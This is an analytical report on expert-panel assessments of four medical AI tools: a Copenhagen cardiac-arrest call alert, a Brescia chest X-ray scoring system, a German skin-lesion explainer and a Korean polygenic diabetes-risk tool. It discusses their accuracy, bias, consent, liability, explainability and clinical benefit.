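About 30 experts took part in the assess phase and then split into four working groups: ethics, machine learning, health care, and law and health care combined. The panel had no direct contact with Corti and signed no non-disclosure agreement, so it had no access to the model or the details of its design. It did get an anonymised dataset from the trial and used it to reproduce the published results, which checked the trial's calculations but not the software.

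The panel's main explanation for the trial's result was that dispatchers may not have trusted the alerts. Most alerts were false, and none came with a reason. Dispatchers might also have seen the system as a way to expose their mistakes. Zicari and colleagues wonder whether the dispatchers, who had helped to design the alert, had avoided a design that would put pressure on them. But the report also states that dispatchers were not involved in the system's design. Perhaps they worked only on the alert, but anyone who wants to involve them more would need to know whether that was so.

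Dispatchers' distrust of the alerts is still only a hypothesis. They recognised 93% of the arrests for which they saw an alert, so they can't have permanently dismissed many correct alerts.

The related worry about alert fatigue also looks weaker because alerts were rare. About 65 dispatchers received 2,581 alerts over the 16-month trial, or roughly one each every 12 days. This may have been too few for them to learn when to rely on the system, since only about seven of each dispatcher's 40 alerts were for real cardiac arrests. Training consisted of hour-long sessions at four staff meetings, and Blomberg and colleagues later wrote that they should have provided more.

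The software also raises a fairness problem. Participants in one workshop heard that it missed more arrests when callers spoke no Danish or had a strong dialect. Corti had trained it only on calls to the Danish service, while some dispatchers also speak English or German. The panel also found that the data was skewed towards older men, but was unsure whether to call this a bias, because older men have the most cardiac arrests. Nobody has published error rates by language or ethnic group.

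How much harm this does depends on how dispatchers respond when there is no alert. A caller who speaks little Danish gets the same service as before if the dispatcher ignores the absence of an alert, but worse service if the dispatcher finds it reassuring. The software missed more arrests when the caller was not beside the patient, but so did the dispatchers. In the 44 calls from 2014 where the caller could not reach the patient, dispatchers recognised 11 arrests and the software recognised 19. These callers could gain from the system even though it makes more errors on their calls than on others, while callers who speak another language probably gain little.

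Callers also didn't know that software was analysing their calls. The panel raised this as a privacy concern, because people can't consent to something they don't know about, and called for a data protection impact assessment. In the trial, only the dispatchers had given consent, since the regional research ethics committee had waived ethical approval.

Liability was unclear. According to the panel, dispatchers bear the ultimate responsibility and would have to justify ignoring a correct alert, even though they cannot find out what triggered it. A patient's family would find it even harder to establish liability, because proving that the system was defective requires details that Corti keeps secret. The system did not have the CE mark that shows a medical device complies with EU requirements. The panel thought the system was very likely a medical device and advised the service to ask the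 authorities. The service told the panel that it had followed the applicable laws.

The panel could find no justification for the balance between missed arrests and false alerts. The operator had said it preferred false alerts because a missed arrest does far more harm, but it had given no reason for this particular threshold. To justify the threshold, it would have to state how many unnecessary ambulances are acceptable for each additional arrest recognised.

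The panel listed ten ethical issues and nine tensions. It classified eight of the tensions as true dilemmas, which no practical solution can resolve. That seems too many. One of the eight is the conflict between accuracy and fairness, which the panel traced to bias in the training data. But the panel's second recommendation is to collect more representative data, or to warn dispatchers when a call is unlike those the model was trained on. If that would help, the conflict is a dilemma in practice rather than a true dilemma, and the operator should work on resolving it.

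### Should dispatchers be free to ignore an alert?

The argument against letting dispatchers overrule the software is that a patient is equally badly off whether the software misses the arrest or the dispatcher dismisses a correct alert. If the software recognises more arrests than dispatchers do, letting them overrule it should lead to more deaths overall than making them follow its advice, and Zicari and colleagues expect this outcome. *To explain or not to explain?*, a later paper by members of the panel and the two project leaders, even suggests that patients might do better if dispatchers had no part in the decision.

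The panel counts the risk that the system could wrongly overrule a dispatcher who is right among the biggest. Under the EU guidelines, AI should inform people's decisions without replacing them, and it would be unfair to hold dispatchers liable for decisions they weren't free to make. Dispatchers might also lose their skill if they got used to deferring to the system. Blomberg and colleagues themselves wrote in their 2019 study that the software should not dispatch ambulances on its own.

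The studies allow a rough test using the 2014 calls, in which the software and the dispatchers both recognised 655 arrests, the software alone another 117, and the dispatchers alone another 10. Relying only on the software would have missed those last 10. Dispatchers who acted on every alert and also on their own suspicions would have caught all 782. The only drawback of this rule is false alarms, because the system never displays a negative prediction and so could never make a dispatcher drop a correct suspicion.

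Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers in the trial had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests in 16 months. Dispatchers missed only 22 of those arrests with an alert on the screen; the other 32 were in the control group, where dispatchers saw no alerts. With full compliance, dispatchers would also have recognised the other arrests in the alert group about 20 seconds sooner. But the service would have sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised.

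Sending twenty-eight ambulances for a chance to save one life may be acceptable, but fewer than one in ten people survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, so most of these patients would still die. Nobody measured how much longer other patients would have waited. The calculation also assumes that dispatchers would work the same way if they had to obey the alerts. They might question callers less carefully, and the software depends on the callers' answers.

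Much of the disagreement is about what it means to "follow" an alert. In the trial article, it means sending an ambulance and a doctor's car at once. In the panel's account, the dispatcher first asks again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and then decides. Asking again takes seconds, so little time is lost even if four out of five alerts are false. It might also catch some omissions. In 15 of the 117 arrests that only the software recognised in 2014, the dispatcher had not asked about consciousness.

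The evidence therefore supports a duty to ask the two questions more strongly than it supports a duty to send an ambulance, but it is not strong evidence. If the panel's account is right, the trial's dispatchers already had instructions to ask, and the article does not report how often they did.

### Would explanations have helped?

The panel's first recommendation was to help dispatchers understand the alerts, for example by showing the words that had contributed most to each one. It also suggested showing tone of voice and breath sounds, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the model as using only words.

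*To explain or not to explain?* considers two possible futures for the system. In one, it remains a black box, meaning that nobody can see how it reaches a prediction. Only excellent results in further trials could then justify wide use. The software would have to handle every accent and dialect in Denmark, or at least recognise when it can't and make no prediction. Dispatchers also need to trust the alerts for a trial to succeed, but the trial is supposed to give them a reason for that trust. This circularity may have affected the first trial. The paper proposes a training course that presents the earlier evidence in terms dispatchers can use.

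In the other future, the alert comes with an explanation. A method called LIME, which builds a simple approximation of a complex model, could highlight the phrases that triggered the alert. A dispatcher who had overlooked the mention of blue lips would then notice it, and one who saw only irrelevant words highlighted could dismiss the alert with more confidence. But the approximation may be wrong, more specialised methods might require Corti's cooperation, and the dispatcher has only seconds to take in the explanation. The paper also cites experiments in which explanations did not make people more likely to follow a system's predictions and sometimes made errors harder to spot.

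The paper concludes that without explanations the system doesn't really support decisions, because dispatchers can only comply or refuse, and so it calls the tool "algorithm-driven". This goes too far, because a dispatcher can check an unexplained alert by asking whether the patient is breathing, just as people can go and look when a smoke alarm sounds. Explanations would matter most when the caller's answers are confused.

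Nobody seems to have tested explanations with Copenhagen's dispatchers afterwards. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, published in 2025, still uses the tool as its example of a system that offers no explanations.

### What became of the system

Zicari and colleagues described their assessment as ongoing. They had identified issues and mapped them to the seven requirements, but had not yet verified the claims about the system. They promised the results in a follow-up paper, which does not appear to have been published. They called their recommendations preliminary, and there is no public record of which ones the service adopted.

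The operator was more confident in its publicity. Region Hovedstaden, the regional government that runs the service, published a catalogue of AI projects, *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), in which the entry on the system has the headline "AI saves more lives" (in Danish). The service's director, a co-author of both studies, says there that dispatchers recognise at best 75% of arrests and that the software makes it possible to recognise 10% more. According to the entry, the system is now a permanent part of decision support and the results have appeared in international journals. It does not mention that the trial found no significant improvement. *To explain or not to explain?* described the system as still in use in February 2022, but its status since then is unclear.

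Corti has taken its software abroad. Pilots that began in France and Italy in 2018 ran into privacy problems and had difficulty obtaining data, according to *Artificial Intelligence & Emergency services*, published by the European association for emergency numbers (EENA). Seattle's fire department, whose medical director, Michael Sayre, is a co-author of both Copenhagen studies, has gone further with the software.

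Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reported that the department has used live prompts from Corti's software since December 2023. The prompts advise dispatchers to transfer callers with apparently minor problems to a nurse line, and don't concern cardiac arrest. A transferred patient who turns out to need an ambulance may wait hours for it, whereas a false alert in Copenhagen sends an ambulance to somebody who doesn't need one.

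Several of the Copenhagen panel's concerns have recurred there. The department does not tell callers about the software and has no figures on whether it improves outcomes. Dispatchers may ignore the prompts without penalty, as in Copenhagen, but this time their behaviour changed, and the department counted a 32% rise in transfers to the nurse line. Sayre had also hoped that dispatchers would use the line at more similar rates, but they did not.

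Beekman found that the city never reviewed the system under its surveillance ordinance. A 2019 memo had raised the possibility of bias by accent, disability and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), but the department had not addressed this warning when the live prompts began. Experts now want the city to suspend the software until it has completed a public evaluation. EMS1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reported in September that city officials are considering whether to start tracking how long callers wait for ambulances. Sayre said in 2025 that the next step was to turn the system on for more serious calls.

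## Chest X-ray scoring in a Brescia hospital during COVID-19

In March 2020 the Spedali Civili, a large public hospital in the northern Italian city of Brescia, filled up with COVID-19 patients. Its doctors needed to know how badly each patient's lungs were affected and whether they were getting worse. CT scans show more than X-rays, but staff had to move infectious and sometimes unstable patients to a CT machine with few free slots, while they could take X-rays at the bedside. But radiologists report X-rays in prose, and a ward doctor who reads three descriptions by three radiologists may not be able to tell whether the patient is improving.

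Two of the hospital's radiologists, Andrea Borghesi and Roberto Maroldi, therefore introduced a number, the Brixia score, and during the first peak the hospital required it for every COVID-19 X-ray. Engineers and radiologists in Brescia then developed BS-Net, software that estimates the score from the image. The hospital began running it experimentally in December 2020, and a Z-Inspection panel assessed it afterwards. *Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19* (Allahabadi, Amann et al., 2022) calls this a "post-hoc self-assessment". It was a joint assessment, because most of the experts came from outside and four of BS-Net's developers co-wrote the report.

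### From an X-ray to six numbers

To score an X-ray, a radiologist divides each lung into an upper, a middle and a lower zone and gives each of the six zones a number:

- 0: nothing abnormal.
- 1: cloudy patches in the tissue around the air sacs.
- 2: cloudy patches there and in the air sacs themselves, but mainly in the tissue around them.
- 3: the same, but mainly in the air sacs.

The total score runs from 0 to 18. Maroldi, Rondi and colleagues (2020), in *Which role for chest x-ray score in predicting the outcome*, followed 953 patients and recorded each patient's highest score. The median was 12 among those who died and 8 among those who went home. The two groups' scores overlapped considerably, so the score predicts outcomes better for groups of patients than for individuals.

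BS-Net first finds the lungs in the image, then rotates, shifts and enlarges it so that the lungs are always in about the same place. It divides the lungs into the six zones and estimates the probability of each of the four scores for each zone. If the probabilities for a zone are 5%, 15%, 70% and 10%, the software proposes a score of 2 with a confidence value of 70%.

The software also produces an explanation map. It splits the X-ray into small patches of similar brightness, blacks out one patch at a time and recalculates the probabilities. The map colours a patch more strongly the more the probabilities change. The method is loosely based on LIME, the technique proposed for the Copenhagen alerts. The panel's technical experts thought it probably shared LIME's weaknesses, such as explanations that vary too much, and noted that the developers had not discussed the method's limits.

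*BS-Net* (Signoroni, Savardi and colleagues, 2020) used 4,703 X-rays from a single month. The paper gives the dates as 4 March to 4 April 2020, while the panel's report gives them as the end of March to the end of April. The team trained the software on 3,311 images, tuned it on 945 and tested it on 447. Each image had a score from the radiologist on duty, one of a staff of about 50. For 150 of the test images, four more radiologists added scores, and the majority view of all five became the reference.

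On those 150 images, the software's total differed from the radiologists' consensus by 1.8 points on average. Any two radiologists differed from each other by 2.6 points, and Signoroni and colleagues conclude that the software outperforms single radiologists. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because individual errors partly cancel out in a consensus, which makes it easier to match than a single radiologist's score. In a later paper, *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), the same team reports that the five radiologists differed from the consensus by about 1.7 points. This slightly understates their error, since their own scores went into the consensus. The software was therefore probably about as good as an average radiologist in Brescia, and possibly somewhat better.

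The software did less well on 192 public images from hospitals around the world. Its scores differed from a senior radiologist's by 2.2 points, while those of a trainee with two years' experience differed by 2.0.

By mid-April 2021 the software had scored more than 19,000 X-rays, each in less than a minute. Radiologists probably didn't read most of these scores, because the hospital no longer required the score and they used the form that displays it for only a fraction of the images.

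### What the panel found

The panel considered three scenarios. In the first, which was the hospital's practice at the time, the software gave radiologists a second opinion. In the second, anyone could upload an X-ray to a website and receive a score. This might help places with few radiologists, and the developers already had a prototype. In the third, researchers would use the software to score large archives of old images.

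More than 50 experts worked in eight groups, one of which coordinated the rest. The published report leaves out the legal findings.

Five groups worried about when radiologists see the software's score. At first, the hospital's radiologists had to save their own score before they could see the software's. They asked for earlier access because it suited their workflow, and the form now shows the software's score from the start. The panel feared anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number you see, and recommended that radiologists look at the software's score only after reporting.

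Savardi and colleagues later tested something close to this with eight trainee radiologists. Each scored 50 X-rays without the software, 50 with the option of opening its score, and 50 with its score always on the screen. Agreement among the trainees rose from 0.665 to 0.788 and then 0.813, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their errors also fell. This is more important than the rise in agreement, because trainees who all copied the same wrong score would agree perfectly.

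When the software was wrong by two to three points, the trainees' errors grew almost as fast as the software's. When it was wrong by more than three, their errors levelled off at just under three points. Savardi and colleagues call this resilience, but it is still above the two points that experienced radiologists had set as the largest acceptable error. No trainee scored the same image both with and without the software, so some of those errors may have come from X-rays that anyone would find hard to score. The trainees preferred to see the software's score after forming their own view, as the panel had recommended.

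Other findings concerned what the score leaves out. It measures cloudiness, whatever the cause, so fluid in the lungs raises it just as pneumonia does, though the treatment is different. A pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the chest and the lung collapses, may need a chest tube at once but does not raise the score. The panel's doctors feared that a low score might wrongly reassure staff on a busy ward.

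Image quality matters too. If a patient can't take a deep breath or has just gone on a ventilator, the X-ray looks different even though the disease is the same. The three outside radiologists concluded that the software could not reliably follow a patient over time. This objection is serious because following patients over time was one of the main reasons for having a score. A radiologist's score has the same problem, but a radiologist can see that the breath was shallow and allow for it.

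The training images came from one hospital, and mostly from older patients and men. The software performed about equally well across ages and sexes, but nobody had tested it on children, and the hospital had not recorded ethnicity beyond nationality. Over 90% of the images came from machines made by three manufacturers, which often update the machines' software without the hospital's input. These gaps matter less in Brescia than they would for the website, whose users might have older machines and patients with other lung diseases.

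The most basic finding was that nobody had shown that the software helps patients. The radiologists welcomed it because their colleagues vary so much in how they read X-rays. The other doctors replied, in effect, that cloudiness is easy to see and often doesn't change the treatment, and that an extra thing to click on takes time during a surge. Both groups could be right, since the software may make radiologists more consistent about something that seldom affects care. The panel recommended a trial of the software alone, the radiologist alone and the two together. To address the other doctors' doubts, the trial would have to track treatment decisions and outcomes as well as the accuracy of the scores.

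Savardi and colleagues say BS-Net suited their study partly because of the panel's work, noting that more than 50 experts had "extensively evaluated" the system and that it appears in the OECD's catalogue. They do not mention that the panel found BS-Net's clinical benefit unproven.

### Does an emergency justify lower standards?

The developers had difficulty getting informed consent from COVID-19 patients in hospital, so the ethics committee and the regional government granted a waiver that relaxed the data protection requirements. The panel could not find out whether the waiver had ended, and there was no plan for managing the data. The panel was also unsure whether the images were anonymised or only pseudonymised, in which case somebody could still link them to a patient. According to another part of the same report, the hospital's IT department guaranteed safe anonymisation.

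Allahabadi and colleagues use the case to ask whether less trustworthy AI systems are acceptable in a pandemic if they reduce the workload, or whether trustworthiness matters even more then.

The argument for relaxing standards is that waiting can harm patients. Slow approval protects them well when the alternative is ordinary good care, but less well when it is an exhausted radiologist with a long queue. According to the report, testers should therefore compare the software with the tired staff it would assist, and "better than average" might be good enough. The report also describes lower standards as easier to accept in a fast pandemic that overwhelms hospitals than during a slow rise in chronic disease.

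Exhaustion is also an argument against relaxing them. Tired people check less, so more of the decision depends on the software and more of its errors get through. Staff also have no time to learn a new tool. The panel's doctors insisted that nobody should use an unvalidated score for life-altering decisions such as limiting a patient's care, although staff in an overwhelmed hospital might be most tempted to use it for those decisions.

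Relaxing consent for the use of existing X-rays exposes patients to a privacy risk, but not to a wrong diagnosis. Speed is also not the only reason to do it. If the developers had used only images from patients who could consent, they would have excluded many of the sickest, and the software might have been worst at the cases that matter most. But if the evidence required before doctors rely on a score is relaxed, a patient could die of a missed pneumothorax.

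The claim that tired radiologists do better with the software also needs its own evidence, and the panel warned against assuming it. The software was trained on scores from radiologists working through the peak. Training on thousands of scores can average out their random errors, but not a scoring habit that the whole staff shared.

The timing weakens the emergency argument further. The ethics committee gave clearance in mid-May 2020, the developers published their first results in June, and the software went into experimental use in December. The extreme overload of the first wave never came back. The developers couldn't have known this in the spring, so it doesn't show that the waiver was wrong, but it is a good reason to give such a waiver an end date. An end date would have only a limited effect here, because the committee also allowed the developers to release the images to researchers,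 and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

Allahabadi and colleagues accept that hospitals may have to adapt standards in an emergency, provided that they do so openly, follow clear procedures and record what they change. They also want hospitals to have policies on consent and patients' rights before the next emergency. These proposals are sensible, though they leave open who should decide. The panel admits that it knew little about how Brescia's ethics committee made its decision, so it could not judge whether the committee had met these conditions.

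ITU's guidance is stricter and rejects unproven tools even in an emergency. The Brescia experiment was a fairly mild case because radiologists could ignore the form altogether.

### Sorting 58 problems with software

The panel's own work raised a practical difficulty. Vetter, Tithi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Sentence Embeddings and Semantic Similarity for Seeking Consensus*, count 58 problems from 51 experts in six of the groups:

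| Working group | Members | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 21 | 23 |
| Doctors and other health experts | 15 | 9 |
| Social science and policy | 5 | 9 |
| Health care ethics | 4 | 8 |
| Radiologists | 3 | 5 |
| Ethics | 3 | 4 |

Many of the 58 descriptions covered the same problem in different words. The panel first tried to sort them by the seven requirements, but the groups had assigned similar problems to very different requirements, so the duplicates ended up far apart. Comparing all the descriptions by hand was too much for any one person.

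Vetter and colleagues built a tool to make a first grouping. It only sorts text, unlike the language models that help to draft some newer assessments. It works in four steps:

1. A language model converts each problem's title and description into a list of 768 numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The tool treats each list as an arrow and calculates the cosine of the angle between every two arrows, cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|). A value of 1 means that they point the same way, and a value near 0 that the texts have little in common.
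3. It links each problem to the one most similar to it. Problems connected by links, directly or through others, form a group.
4. Within each group it ranks the problems with PageRank, a method first used for web pages, which puts those with many incoming links at the top.

This produced 11 groups. A second version, which reduced the 768 numbers to two and looked for dense clusters, produced 12. Many of the groups overlapped heavily. The panel used only the first version, as a starting point for discussion, and participants found it made the other groups' work much easier to follow.

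The tool sometimes relied too much on shared words. One expert had written that the system would be more transparent if other people had access to it, and another was worried about data safety if engineers from outside medicine had access. The tool grouped these nearly opposite concerns because both were about access. It also grouped every problem that contained the word "score", and people later had to move some of them.

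The third step has a further limitation. It links every problem to its nearest neighbour, however distant, so a problem unlike all the others still ends up in a group. It will also tend to rank low there, because few others resemble it. Yet a problem that only one expert noticed may be that expert's most valuable contribution. Vetter and colleagues found some poor matches of this kind and say that their low rank made them easy to spot, but a hurried panel could just as easily skip them.

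The tool also couldn't determine whether two similar descriptions were about the same problem, so the experts had to decide that by discussion. Its developers judged the groupings by reading them and had no second assessment on which to test the tool.

### Would another panel find the same problems?

The panel's groups wrote their first reports separately, which gives some evidence of whether another panel would find the same problems. Each of the five problems the panel considered most important came from at least two groups. Five groups raised anchoring, and three raised the unrepresentative training data. Another panel would very likely notice these. However, the groups weren't fully independent, because they had attended the same workshops, relied on the same information from the hospital and read each other's drafts before finishing their own.

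Only two groups, the doctors and the health care ethicists, found that the software's clinical benefit was unproven. The radiologists are not listed as raising this, so a smaller panel with radiologists as its only medical members might have missed what was arguably the software's main problem.

The details look less dependable. The radiologists called the software a robust method but also judged it not robust enough to handle differences in how staff take X-rays. The technical group listed the display of confidence values as missing, although according to the report the form shows them.

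There appears to be no published trial in which two panels assessed the same system. The nearest evidence comes from experts who rated the answers of AI chatbots, which is a narrower task than assessing a system in a hospital.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health. Their agreement was 0.269, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything under 0.40 is poor. It was lowest, at 0.087, on boundaries and ethical disclaimers. The experts disagreed systematically because they held different views about what an AI should do at all. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a project that tests how chatbots affect people. Outside experts judged conversations by 18 criteria. For four of these, several experts rated the same conversations, and pairs of experts agreed 44% to 73% of the time, depending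 on the criterion.

Agreement was higher when the experts had more guidance. For *PrinciplismQA* (2025), three clinicians graded answers to medical ethics questions against a list of key points that a good answer should contain, and their agreement was 0.67. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that a panel would be more consistent with an agreed list of things to check than without one. However, experts given a list may stop looking for anything that isn't on it.

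A Z-Inspection panel settles disagreements by discussion, so its final report may look more certain than its members were. One of the ethics groups in Brescia needed three meetings to map its problems, and its members came to share an understanding of the requirements as they met. Discussion is a good way to reach a considered view, but it can't show whether a different group would have reached the same one.

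The developers asked five Brescia radiologists to score the same 150 X-rays. The radiologists disagreed considerably, with agreement on the zone scores of about 0.4, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Nobody tested the expert panel's assessment in the same way, although its 51 members could have been split into three panels of 17, each with a mix of specialists, and their conclusions compared.

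Two panels would allow a rough estimate of how many problems both had missed. Suppose one finds 30 problems and the other 24, with 18 in common. The second panel has then found 18 of the first panel's 30, or 60%. If it also found about 60% of all the problems, the total is 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. Together the panels found 36, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because problems that one panel overlooks tend to be hard for the other to spot as well.

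## Skin-lesion and diabetes-risk tools assessed during design

The Copenhagen and Brescia panels examined software that was already running. Two other Z-Inspection panels started before any clinic depended on the system. One worked on a German prototype that explains how a computer evaluates images of moles, and the other on a Korean tool that shows which genes raise a person's inherited risk of diabetes. Both projects combined joint assessment with co-design.

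Both tools only explain predictions made by another program or formula, on the theory that doctors will use a result they understand. Both panels eventually asked what a doctor would do differently after reading the explanation.

### Explaining a skin-cancer classifier

Dermatologists examine suspicious moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. In experiments, neural networks that classify dermatoscope images have matched or beaten well-trained dermatologists at recognising melanoma, which causes most deaths from skin tumours. Clinics have been slow to adopt them. A team at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) thought the main reason was that nobody could see how the networks reached their classifications, so it built exAID (Explainable AI in Dermatology), an add-on for existing classifiers. *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare*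 (Zicari et al., 2021) describes how 35 experts assessed exAID early in its design.

A neural network turns an image into a long list of numbers that mean nothing to a doctor. ExAID translates them with a method by Lucieri and colleagues, in three steps:

1. It searches the network's numbers for signs that dermatologists learn to recognise, such as streaks, irregular dots or a blue-whitish veil, and estimates how strongly each is present.
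2. Fixed rules turn these estimates into a short written explanation.
3. A heat map marks the part of the image where each sign appears.

The signs come from an established seven-point checklist. The dermatologists on the panel liked the principle, because a colleague who gives a second opinion also gives reasons. But they pointed out that dermatologists have no uniformly accepted criteria for reading dermatoscope images, and that many learned the skill on weekend courses or from books. Some might not use the same terms as the explanations. Doctors also sometimes use a device only because they can bill for it, and ignore what it shows.

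The panel first asked whether anybody needed the system. The question was fair because the developers had started from a technical problem. They wanted to show that they could explain a deep neural network's classifications, and had done so with public skin images and an open-access classifier. They had not decided whether the users would be dermatologists or people checking their own moles at home.

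### Melanomas that would never have killed anyone

The dermatologists saw unnecessary surgery as the problem. They remove roughly 6 to 22 lesions for every melanoma they find, partly because they fear being sued for missing one. A tool that let them leave more harmless moles alone would be very helpful. They also wanted to find melanomas early, and thought removing a mole did little harm because it takes a minor cut and no general anaesthetic.

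The panel's specialists in evidence-based medicine objected that some melanomas are harmless too. Overdiagnosis means correctly diagnosing a condition that would never have hurt the patient. Unlike with a false alarm, the laboratory confirms the cancer. An Australian study that the panel cites estimated that 54% of melanomas diagnosed in women and 58% of those diagnosed in men in 2012 were overdiagnosed. Doctors cannot reliably tell before removing a melanoma whether it would have spread.

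Overdiagnosis also makes a detection tool look better than it is. Suppose 100 people in a region have a dangerous melanoma and 20 of them die of it within five years, so five-year survival is 80%. A more sensitive tool finds another 100 melanomas that would never have done harm. Now 180 of 200 patients are alive after five years, and survival has risen to 90%. The same 20 people have died, and 100 others have had surgery and live with a cancer diagnosis.

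The specialists therefore wanted to judge any such tool by deaths in the population, and opposed screening until randomised trials showed that it prevents illness or death. One of them had co-written a systematic review that found no such evidence. The dermatologists and the AI engineers replied that more sensitive screening would catch some melanomas that would have spread, and that this outweighed the harm of a small skin cut for everyone else. The patient representative said that only the patient can judge whether a harm is small.

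A large enough trial could resolve the factual part of this dispute, which is how many deaths screening prevents, if any. The dermatologists and the specialists would probably still disagree about how many unnecessary cancer diagnoses are acceptable for each death prevented, which no trial can determine.

The panel also proposed testing whether the software does harm by comparing its missed melanomas and false alarms with those of current practice. The software would pass if both were lower and fail if both were higher. If one were lower and the other higher, people would have to weigh the two harms. But the testers would settle each case by examining the tissue in a laboratory, where a harmless melanoma counts as a correct detection. Software could therefore pass and still lead to more healthy people being diagnosed with cancer. The specialists had already proposed a better table, with separate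 rows for harmful and harmless disease. Nobody can tell which row an individual patient belongs in, so the numbers would have to come from comparing large groups over many years.

Home use would make overdiagnosis worse. People who check their own moles are less likely to have melanoma than patients referred by a doctor, so a larger share of the tool's alarms would be false, for the same reason as in Copenhagen. If millions of people used it, the tool would in effect become a screening programme that no health authority had approved.

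### Skin types missing from the data

The classifier's training images included no dark skin, nails, genitals or mouth lining, and no common alterations such as scars, burns and tattoos. Zicari and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the classifier outside these limits, and ask what would stop people from doing so.

The experts in population health added that white patients and patients of colour have different needs. Melanoma is most common among white people, and so is overdiagnosis. People of colour who get it are far more likely to die of it, because doctors tend to diagnose it late. A tool that makes dermatologists more reluctant to remove moles could therefore help most white patients and harm some patients of colour.

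Zicari and colleagues also set out an argument that the tool's bias might make it fair. Melanoma is 20 to 30 times rarer in the black population than in the white population, and classical ideas of fairness allow unequal resources for unequal needs. They leave the matter open, noting that the death rate is higher among black patients and that overdiagnosis may account for part of the difference in frequency.

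The argument seems to treat two separate decisions as one. Rarity may justify spending less on collecting images of dark skin, but it does not justify giving a verdict on a dark-skinned patient's mole without any relevant data. At this stage, it would cost the developers very little to prevent the software from assessing skin types absent from its training data. This would not help the patient either, and late diagnosis, the problem the population-health experts raised, would remain.

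### A change of aim

These discussions led DFKI to redefine the system's main aim. Zicari and colleagues present this as the first outcome of the co-design but do not specify the new aim. They say the engineers had not considered overdiagnosis and would have to address it before deployment.

Better explanations can't solve that problem. ExAID can show a dermatologist why the classifier suspects melanoma, but not whether the melanoma is dangerous, because the classifier was trained on diagnoses that don't make that distinction. The panel was right to consider the tool's aim before the details of the heat maps.

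Three of the experts provided the patients' view, including a journalist who had undergone skin checks for his own research. The panel had no group of actual patients but planned to involve some in the next round. This was a weakness because the assessment depended partly on what patients would consider a small harm.

Later work has supported the developers' original hunch that explanations would increase trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) describes a classifier that first predicts the visual signs of melanoma, then diagnoses it if it detects at least two. ExAID instead adds an explanation to a diagnosis that a separate network has already made. The classifier's explanations increased doctors' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. Greater trust and confidence do not necessarily help patients, since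 a doctor can confidently and correctly diagnose a melanoma that did not need treatment.

### How a polygenic score works

The Korean tool has a similar purpose in a different field. Many people develop type 2 diabetes partly because of their genes, but no single gene decides it. Researchers therefore use a polygenic risk score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, sometimes more than a million. A person carries zero, one or two copies of each variant. By comparing the genomes of many people with and without the disease, researchers estimate a weight for each variant, and the score is the sum of the weights times the copies:

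score = β₁G₁ + β₂G₂ + … + βₙGₙ

Here β is a variant's weight and G is the number of copies. Some variants protect against the disease and have negative weights. According to *Polygenic Risk Score Implementation into Clinical Practice for Primary Prevention*, it is uncertain whether other variants have an important biological role.

A single number gives a doctor little to talk about. Kim and Lee (2025), in *XPRS*, present software from Seoul National University that divides the score among genes. Take an invented score with only three variants in two genes:

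| Variant | Gene | Weight | Copies this person has | Average copies | Effect compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.30 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.30 × 1.2 = +0.36 |
| 2 | A | 0.10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 × (−1.0) = −0.10 |
| 3 | B | −0.20 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.20 × 0.5 = −0.10 |

This person's score is 0.60 + 0 − 0.20 = 0.40, and the population average is 0.24 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.24, so the person is 0.16 above average. Gene A accounts for +0.26 of the difference and gene B for −0.10.

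Kim and Lee note that these amounts are Shapley values. In game theory, Shapley values divide a joint result among the players by averaging what each player adds over every possible order of joining. In a plain sum, a variant adds the same amount in any order, so the calculation reduces to the subtraction in the table. The explanation is therefore exact, whereas the method in Brescia and the one experts proposed for Copenhagen only approximate what a complex model does.

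However, it is exact only as an account of the score. XPRS first assigns each variant to one or more genes, mostly by distance along the DNA, and then merges genes that share many variants into regions. The genes to which it attributes a variant's contribution therefore depend partly on settings that the user can change.

Kim and Lee's example also shows how little one gene may explain. The person they picked from a public database scored in the top 2% of the East Asian population. The gene that raised the score most, CDKAL1, raised it by 0.028. If the score is in standard deviations, as their description suggests, someone in the top 2% is at least about 2.05 above average, so CDKAL1 accounts for less than 1.5% of the excess. A doctor who told this person that their risk comes from CDKAL1 would seriously mislead them.

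### What the Seoul panel found

Beuthan and colleagues assessed XPRS in three working groups with fourteen members in total. Seven worked on ethics, law and human rights, five on medicine and two on the technology. No member is listed as a patient representative. The technical group rated the tool at readiness level 5 to 6 out of 9 and judged it not yet ready for clinical use.

The medical group mainly found that nobody had defined a clinical decision for the tool to support. Doctors would need to know who should use it, at what point in a patient's care and for what. The report lists three possible uses. Doctors could explain to patients why their genetic risk is high. They could recommend more glucose tests, a lifestyle programme or earlier medication. Or they could plan closer follow-up. The last two depend on how high the score is, not on which genes raised it. Only the first needs XPRS,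 and its value depends on whether patients do something useful with the explanation.

The underlying score leaves out weight, diet and exercise, and doctors already have validated formulas that predict diabetes from ordinary clinical information. Beuthan and colleagues also cite research in which one polygenic score classed people as high-risk and another did not. XPRS would explain either score in detail, and a doctor might take the detail as a sign of reliability and overlook these problems.

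Nobody had tested the explanations on clinicians. Kim and Lee write that XPRS can improve communication between doctors and patients, but both the medical and technical groups treated this claim as unproven. Charts of genes may suit a geneticist but be useless in a ten-minute consultation. The medical group wanted separate explanations for doctors and patients, with a plain statement of what the score should not be used for. The technical group noted that showing patients the output directly "opens a can of worms", and had assumed that patients would hear results only from their doctors.

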